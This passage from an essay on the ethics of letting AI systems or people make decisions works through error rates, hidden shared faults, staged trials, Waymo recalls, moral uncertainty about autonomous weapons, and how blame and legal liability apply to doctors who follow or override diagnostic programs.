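This is reasonable as a temporary measure, but somebody has to know which groups the program serves badly. One validation sample provides almost no information about a program's error rate. *Generalization*, a paper on AI in patient care, adds that excluding patients by social category instead of biological difference could perpetuate injustice. Excluded patients also depend on doctors keeping their skills. If doctors who relied on the program for the 900 lost skill and began to miss 35 per cent of cancers in the other 100, those 100 would do no better than if the program had diagnosed them.

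Another option is to keep the test for everyone but interpret its results differently. Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, describe a bowel cancer test that measures blood in stool. Women tend to have less blood in their samples than men, so a single threshold misses more of their cancers. Britain used one threshold, 120 micrograms per gram, while Sweden used 40 for women and 80 for men. The Swedish thresholds made detection more equal but also led to more colonoscopies that found nothing.

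This works because the test is informative for women once doctors set the right threshold. If a program has learned almost nothing about a group, a lower threshold may mostly add false alarms. A program also can't treat groups equally in every respect. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* notes that when a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect program can't equalize three measures across both groups at once: the share of cases missed, the share of healthy people falsely flagged, and the share of alarms that are false. It is more realistic to require that each group do at least as well with the program as without it.

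Patients can protect themselves to some extent if they know the risk. Berz argues that English law may require a doctor to tell a patient when a program is known to perform worse for her group. If nobody has tested the program on that group, the doctor may have nothing to disclose. A hospital could therefore avoid disclosure by not testing, which is another reason for a duty to test.

Selective use is much harder in war, because a commander can't choose a different decider for each person on a street. Bruun and Bo would limit autonomous weapons to situations where bias is unlikely to cause harm, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects with no civilians nearby. That limit would protect migrant workers and wheelchair users, but it would leave decisions in towns to people, even where the weapons would kill fewer civilians overall.

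### Victims nobody can identify in advance

Sometimes nobody knows which patients a program will fail. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) imagines a vaccine that carries a small risk of serious harm. If a random mutation causes the harm, everyone has a good chance of escaping it, and the victim is just unlucky. If a genetic predisposition causes it, the victim was certain to be harmed from the start, though nobody could have known who it would be. Steuwer thinks the victim has a much stronger complaint in the second case.

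Steuwer supports this with a story from the Second World War that Anatol Rapoport told but could not verify. Pilots at an Allied base in the Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half would stay behind and half would carry more bombs but too little fuel to return. The chance of survival would have risen to one in two, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks this was right because the plan sent half the pilots to certain death.

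Many diagnostic programs always give the same output for the same scan, so some of the patients they misdiagnose are doomed in this sense. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the machine cut the error rate from 10 to 6 per cent. As far as any patient can tell beforehand, her risk falls. But the machine is certain to misread 40 scans that the person would have read correctly, so for those patients the change is like F.

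This objection is weaker than it seems, because the person would misread 80 scans that the machine reads correctly. If those mistakes also depend on what is in the scans, those 80 patients are as certain to have their scans misread by the person as the 40 are by the machine. Steuwer allows us to add up complaints of similar strength, so his view can favour the machine. His view counts more against the machine if the person's mistakes depend on luck, such as whether a radiologist is tired. Still, few patients would choose a 10 per cent risk of error over a 6 per cent risk because the larger one depended on luck. Steuwer would give little weight to their preference for the smaller risk, since some of them would have it only because they didn't know that the machine would misread their scans.

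Contractualists disagree about how to treat such cases. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends judging a risky policy by its results for the people it actually harms, while Suikkanen would count both the harms and the risks people have to live under. On any of these views, it is worth finding out what the 40 scans have in common, so that a radiologist could read similar scans instead of the machine.

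### The average doctor and this doctor

The human error rate is also an average. In the Max Planck research mentioned earlier, groups of AI models were more accurate than 85 per cent of the doctors, so roughly 15 per cent did at least as well as the models. Berz argues that a patient who accuses her doctor of negligence for not deferring to a program must show that the program had a decisive advantage over that particular doctor in her case. The available performance figures seldom allow such a comparison. A general duty to follow the program would therefore ignore differences in skill among doctors.

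Her argument is correct. If an excellent radiologist misses 5 per cent of cancers and the program misses 10 per cent, making her follow the program would double her patients' risk of a missed cancer. But few doctors can know they are this good. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 scans a year and 35 of them show cancer. If she misses a fifth of the cancers, she will miss 7 in an average year, but often as few as 4 or as many as 10. A colleague who misses only a tenth will also miss 4 or more in nearly half of years. Neither will know her own total until the missed cancers are found, which can take years.

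If doctors could exempt themselves from using the program, many who make more errors than it does might do so. Suppose a hospital system has 100 doctors. Per 100 patients, 15 of them make 2 fewer errors than the program, and the other 85 make 5 more. The 15 opt out, but so do 25 of the others, who overrate themselves. If each of these 40 doctors sees 100 patients, the 15 prevent 30 errors in total and the 25 add 125.

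Berz's position also conflicts slightly with the law she describes. That law judges a doctor by what a reasonably competent colleague would do, so that courts don't have to adjust the standard to each defendant's experience. Special knowledge still counts, but a doctor would need evidence of having it.

A hospital could provide that evidence by having its radiologists read old scans whose outcomes are known. If the set included 200 cancers, a radiologist who misses a fifth of cancers would miss about 40, and one who misses a tenth would miss about 20. Chance would rarely hide a difference that large. The hospital could let radiologists who clearly beat the program overrule it freely, and expect the others to give a specific reason for overruling it. Patients usually can't choose who reads their scans, so until the hospital has tested its radiologists, the average error rate among radiologists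 is a patient's best estimate of the risk that hers will misread her scan.

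## How uncertainty and moral risk affect the duty and the blame

People choosing between a human and a machine to make a decision have to rely on estimated error rates, which may be badly wrong. They may also be unsure whether it wrongs somebody to let a machine decide, even when the machine makes no mistake. Both kinds of doubt affect what they ought to choose and whether they deserve blame if the choice turns out badly.

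### A fault that every copy shares

Radiologists' mistakes are scattered, but copies of one program can all fail on the same kind of scan.

Suppose people make 10 errors in 1,000 decisions. Tests suggest that the machine makes 6, but there is a probability *p* that it has a hidden fault and will make 100. The expected number of errors is then

6(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 6 + 94*p*

This equals 10 when *p* is 4/94, or about 4.3 per cent. Someone who must choose now and thinks the chance of such a fault is 5 per cent should keep people making the decisions, even though the machine is 95 per cent likely to be better.

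The smaller the machine's advantage in accuracy, the smaller the chance of the fault needed to cancel it. If the machine makes 9 errors when working properly, a 1.1 per cent chance is enough, but if it makes only 1, the chance has to be about 9 per cent.

When the expected errors are equal, a patient has no reason of her own to care whether they cluster, because her risk is 1 per cent either way. Hospital managers may care, because they could cope with a few missed infections each month but not with hundreds in one week. But clustered errors are easier to notice, and one repair can reach every copy of the machine, whereas a country's radiologists cannot all be retrained so quickly.

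### The record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis provide some of the best public evidence about shared faults. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, compares its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles to June 2026. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death, which means about 3 of these serious crashes instead of 58.

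The company makes this comparison itself, but it uses legally required crash reports and publishes the data so that others can check it. It raises the human figure for injury crashes because people don't report roughly a third of them to the police. The 95 per cent figure doesn't depend on that adjustment.

The human figures leave out freeways, where a shared fault appeared. On 18 May 2026 seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator. The report estimated that all 3,871 recalled cars had the defect.

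The repair also covered the whole fleet. Waymo took its cars off freeways, began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. It acted even faster in April, when one empty car failed to stop for a flooded stretch of road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted the whole fleet the same day.

But a general repair can also fail everywhere. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. California then barred the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also stopped driving on freeways elsewhere and recalled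 all 4,488 of its cars.

Another repair is in doubt. In November 2025 Waymo updated its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses, and it said it believed they now handled this better than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made updates. A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the repair, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fleet has grown since then, so this doesn't prove the repair did nothing.

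Waymo estimates that its cars have prevented 841 injury crashes, and so far these faults seem to have done far less harm than that. That may be partly luck, since a car in a closed lane could easily have hit a construction worker. The estimate also leaves out freeways, so it is little evidence of how safe the cars are there. California's response takes account of this by removing the cars from the roads where the fault kept recurring and leaving them running in cities, where their record is good.

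### The cost of waiting

If the machine has no hidden fault, leaving decisions to people leads to 4 avoidable errors in every 1,000. A country that makes a million such decisions a year would make 4,000 avoidable errors each year if it left them to people out of caution.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the think tank RAND estimated how many lives would be saved by allowing driverless cars on sale when they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver, and how many by waiting until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020, are about 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, they go on sale only in 2040, when they are almost perfect, and save 580,000.

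Introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the short run in most of them. One reason is that the researchers expected the cars to improve faster the more they were driven.

The study is a strong argument against waiting for perfection, but a weaker one for selling a car as soon as it seems 10 per cent safer, because the comparison assumes the car's safety is known. Kalra herself pointed out that there was no accepted way to tell when a model had become safer than a human driver. If a car seems 10 per cent safer, a chance of little more than 1 per cent that it has the hidden fault in the example would cancel the benefit.

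Kalra also worried that a backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought that the right time was probably somewhere between the two policies. (Kalra's spouse co-founded a driverless-vehicle company, which RAND disclosed and says had no influence on the report.)

### Testing in stages

A health service can run a trial instead of either trusting the machine outright or waiting. Suppose it faces 100,000 decisions. The machine makes 1,000 of them in the trial, and people make another 9,000. The service then uses whichever did better for the remaining 90,000. A sound machine would make about 6 errors in the trial and a faulty one about 100, so the service could easily tell them apart.

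| Chance of a hidden fault | Errors if people decide everything | Errors if the machine decides everything | Errors with a trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 694 | 641 |
| 4.3% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 655 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,540 | 681 |

On these figures, the trial is the best policy unless the chance that the machine is faulty is below about 0.4 per cent or above about 80 per cent. If the machine is faulty, the trial causes 90 additional errors, whereas adopting the machine for everyone would cause 9,000. If the machine is sound, the delay causes 36 avoidable errors. So where such a trial is possible, refusing to test the machine is hard to defend at almost any reasonable level of doubt.

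The Swedish breast-screening trial worked somewhat like this. According to Sánchez, the researchers first checked the results for 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the program and 5.1 without it. That difference could have been due to chance, but it was good evidence that screening had not become worse. Only the full results showed a clear increase. A radiologist also read every scan, which limited the harm that a bad program could do. The hospitals that adopted Epic's sepsis program without independent tests had no such early check.

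A trial finds only the faults that show up during it. Testing the machine on a thousand dry days doesn't show how well it works when roads flood, and a later software update can introduce a fault that the tested version didn't have. The service therefore has to extend the machine's use gradually to new places and conditions, and keep counting errors afterwards.

Armies have a harder task because the enemy can wait until a weapon is in wide use before revealing a way to fool it. An army could start by using autonomous weapons where Simpson and Müller think some of them are most likely to be acceptable, such as underwater or on almost uninhabited land. But success there would be weak evidence of how well the weapons would work in towns.

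### Doubt about whether machine killing is wrong

Suppose a defence minister knows that for every 100 lawful targets, human targeting wrongly kills 10 civilians and machine targeting wrongly kills 6. She isn't convinced by the argument that killing by machine is disrespectful, but she can't rule it out. If she chooses the machine, she takes a moral risk in the philosophers' usual sense, not Riesen's.

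She could treat this doubt like doubt about facts. Let *c* be how likely she thinks it is, from 0 to 1, that being killed by a machine wrongs a lawful target. Let *k* be how bad that wrong would be, as a fraction of a wrongful death. The expected wrong from using the machine is then 6 + 100*ck*, which equals 10 when *ck* is 0.04.

If she thinks there is one chance in five that machine killing wrongs its targets, she should refuse the machine if the wrong would be more than a fifth as bad as a wrongful death. If she thinks the chance is even, 8 per cent of a wrongful death is enough. The threshold is low because the possible wrong is done to all 100 targets, while the machine spares only 4 civilians. (The 6 civilians whom the machine kills would presumably suffer the same wrong, which lowers the threshold to about 0.038.)

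The threshold is even lower where there are few civilians. If human targeting in a desert wrongly kills one civilian per 100 targets and the machine one per 200, *ck* needs to be only 0.005. This is awkward for Arkin and others who recommend autonomous weapons for such places, because the machine saves few civilians there but may wrong just as many soldiers.

The available alternatives matter too. Asaro would let software advise a person who makes the decision. If that arrangement wrongly killed 7 civilians per 100 targets, letting the machine decide would save only one more civilian, so a *ck* above 0.01 would rule out giving it the decision.

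Refusing the machine also carries moral risk. The minister may suspect that knowingly choosing the deadlier method makes the 4 additional deaths worse than deaths from ordinary mistakes. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it makes each of them 50% worse, the threshold rises from 0.04 to 0.044.

### Whether the two wrongs can be compared

The calculation needs a value for *k*, and many philosophers doubt that there is one. If the minister were sure of a moral theory on which disrespect and death are both bad, she could ask how much disrespect it would justify to save a life. But she is unsure which theory is true. Under one theory, she should minimise wrongful deaths, regardless of who or what does the killing. Another forbids delegating the killing, without equating that wrong to any number of lives. Neither theory provides a scale for comparing its wrongs with the other's.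 Similarly, you can't average one film critic's marks out of ten with another's "go" or "don't go". James Hudson (1989) and Edward Gracely (1996) raised objections of this kind.

Absolute prohibitions also lead to a problem philosophers call fanaticism. If *k* is infinite, any credence above zero makes the expected wrong infinite. Even a one-in-a-million doubt would oblige the minister to refuse the machine, however many civilians it would save. If she also gave some credence to an absolute duty to protect civilians, both options would be infinitely bad and the calculation would give no answer.

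Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that we treat the stakes of a choice as equal under every moral theory, by giving each theory's best option one fixed score and its worst option another. With only two options, the minister would follow whichever view she thought more likely. She would get the same advice if the machine saved 400 civilians instead of 4, which seems wrong.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose a way to compare moral theories that have no common scale. They adjust each theory's scores by how widely those scores vary over many possible choices, so a choice with 400 lives at stake can count for more than one with 4. For theories that only rank options, they suggest a voting rule.

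Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman avoid the comparison by recommending that people act on the theory they find most credible. Under their recommendation, the minister should use the machine if she is 60 per cent confident in a theory on which killing lawful targets by machine does not wrong them, however serious the wrong would be if she were mistaken. We don't treat other risks like this; few people, for example, would serve a guest with a nut allergy a cake that was 60 per cent likely to be free of nuts.

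Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson go further and deny that moral doubt of this kind changes what a person ought to do. On their view, if machine killing doesn't wrong lawful targets, the minister's worry that it might wrong them cannot justify 4 more civilian deaths. They may be right, but their view doesn't help her decide, because she doesn't know whether it wrongs them.

The formula is still useful for checking whether a position is consistent. Suppose the minister refuses the machine because of a doubt she puts at 1 in 100. On the formula, her refusal makes sense only if *k* is at least 4, which means that killing an enemy soldier by machine is at least four times as bad as wrongfully killing a civilian, and hardly anyone believes that. If she put the doubt at one half, her refusal would be much easier to defend.

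### What each person could have known

Suppose the machine was in fact better, and people died because someone kept it from deciding. Whether that person deserves blame depends largely on what they could reasonably have known.

Frank Jackson's 1991 example shows why the outcome doesn't settle what someone ought to do. A doctor can treat her patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. The first will partly relieve it. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She ought to give him the first drug, even though she knows it isn't the best one for him.

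Similarly, if a hospital can't test a machine that has a 10 per cent chance of the serious hidden fault, it is right to refuse the machine, given the figures above. The machine will probably turn out to be sound, with a 90 per cent chance, and the refusal will then look foolish, but the hospital's managers will not deserve blame for that.

A hospital board that doesn't know whether a program is more accurate than its radiologists has less excuse if it could have tested the program. In a 1983 paper Holly Smith described a doctor who damages a premature baby's sight by giving it too much oxygen. A medical journal had recently shown that less was enough, but the doctor had not read it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a doctor is to blame for the injury or only for failing to keep up. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that ignorance excuses people unless it results from something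 they did knowing it was wrong. Few hospital boards would be to blame by this standard, because few avoid comparing their radiologists with a program while knowing that it is wrong to do so. George Sher argues that people can be to blame for what they failed to realise. His view seems the better one for hospital boards, since finding out which method harms fewer patients is part of their job.

A doctor or soldier who overrides the machine usually knows more than the board about the case and less about the machine. The radiologist can examine the patient's history, but she depends on the hospital to tell her how often the program is wrong. If it never told her, and she overrides the program because she is mistaken about it, most of the blame belongs to the hospital. A soldier may have only seconds to decide, and may be under orders to keep a weapon in manual mode. Simpson and Müller mention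 a controversial idea that low-ranking soldiers are sometimes justified, and not merely excused, in obeying unjust orders. If so, the soldier who obeys may do nothing wrong, and the blame belongs to whoever gave the order.

Legislators can consult experts, but they must decide for many hospitals or armies at once, and a ban covers machines that nobody has built yet. The ban can also prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that would show it was a mistake. A legislator who bans a doubtful machine this year may be acting reasonably, but she has a much weaker excuse if the ban is still in force ten years later and allows no trials, because she has helped to keep herself ignorant.

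Simpson and Müller think public authorities that fail to regulate autonomous weapons are to blame, unless they have an excuse, for wrongful killings in conditions the weapons should have been able to handle. They add that an engineer who builds a system to the legal standard may be exempt from responsibility if he is reasonably unaware that morality requires more. The same seems true of a radiologist who follows an outdated national guideline she has no reason to doubt.

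A legislator may know all the relevant facts and ban autonomous weapons because she believes that killing by machine is disrespectful. If she is wrong, her mistake is a moral one. Rosen thinks that moral ignorance can excuse people as factual ignorance does. Harman thinks it usually doesn't, because believing that a serious wrong is acceptable tends to involve caring too little about its victims. But this legislator may care a great deal about civilians, and philosophers disagree about whether killing by machine is disrespectful. A legislator who never asked how many more civilians would die under the ban is easier to blame.

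### When a reasonable override turns out wrong

The radiologist who overrode the program only for patients with a surgical scar at the suspicious spot was right in 12 of 15 cases. In the other 3, she had the same good reason but was wrong. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she doesn't deserve blame for those 3. If she were blamed anyway and stopped overriding the program, the hospital would avoid 3 errors but make 12 others.

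If a missed cancer were 25 times as bad as a false alarm, she would be justified in dismissing a marked scan only if the chance that the patient was healthy were above 25 in 26. A record of 12 in 15 is well short of that. If she knew these figures and dismissed the scan anyway, she would be at fault, even if the patient turned out to be healthy.

Two doctors who override the program out of irritation are equally careless, even if one happens to be right and the other's patient dies. People tend to blame the second doctor much more. The outcome may be a sensible basis for deciding who pays compensation, since only one patient was harmed, but it is a poor measure of how careful either doctor was.

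### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Several experiments have asked ordinary people to judge doctors in invented malpractice cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants mostly thought that following the advice was reasonable, even when it departed from standard care. They were more divided about doctors who rejected advice to use a non-standard treatment and gave the standard one.

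This differs from the migraine example, where lawyers expect courts to base liability only on the drug. The participants seem to have regarded the program's advice as a good reason in itself.

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes a 2025 experiment, led by Brown's Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had overlooked an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, and half did when an AI system had also missed the bleed. When the system had found the bleed, nearly three quarters sided with the patient.

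Learning the system's error rates made participants more lenient. When both the system and the radiologist had missed the bleed, a third of participants who were told how often the system wrongly cleared a scan sided with the patient, compared with half of those who weren't told.

Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic, and sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes. That explains leniency towards a radiologist who disagreed with the system, but it fits less well when the two agreed, because learning that a system is unreliable should make its agreement a worse excuse. If the stated error rate was low, participants may have inferred that a bleed missed by such an accurate system must have been hard to see.

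Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up by the same team with nearly 300 mock jurors. As before, the radiologist in the case had missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75 per cent of the jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reviewing the scan once, but only 53 per cent thought so when the radiologist had reviewed it twice, even though the mistake and the harm to the patient were the same.

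These findings may not predict verdicts. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, and most claims never reach a jury. AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up can't predict real outcomes, and that a second review may not help a radiologist when the AI also missed the abnormality. In many countries, court-appointed experts determine liability instead of jurors. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) used a cross-national randomised trial to study whether the American pattern extends to those legal systems.

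### When the blame is deserved

The jurors were partly justified in judging a radiologist more harshly when she had contradicted the machine. She had a warning that a radiologist working alone would not have had, and someone who ignores a warning is usually more to blame than someone who never received one.

How much more depends on how often the warnings are false. The breast-screening program in the earlier example marks 99 women in 1,000 as suspicious, and 9 of them have cancer. A radiologist who dismissed these warnings without looking at the scans would be right ten times out of eleven. That wouldn't justify dismissing them, since a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm. But patients don't sue over correct dismissals, so a jury hears only about the missed cancer. Unless the jurors are told the error rate, they may assume that anyone who contradicts the program is probably wrong.

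The leniency towards a radiologist who reviewed the scan twice is also reasonable if a second look finds some of the bleeds that the first one missed, because in that case she took more care. If it rarely finds any, the hospital is paying for a procedure that mainly protects its radiologists from blame.

This pattern of blame could also discourage hospitals from using AI. In the brain-bleed case, a radiologist who worked without AI lost less often than one whose AI had found the bleed. A hospital without the system may miss more bleeds, but its patients cannot show a jury that the hospital's own AI had detected the bleed.
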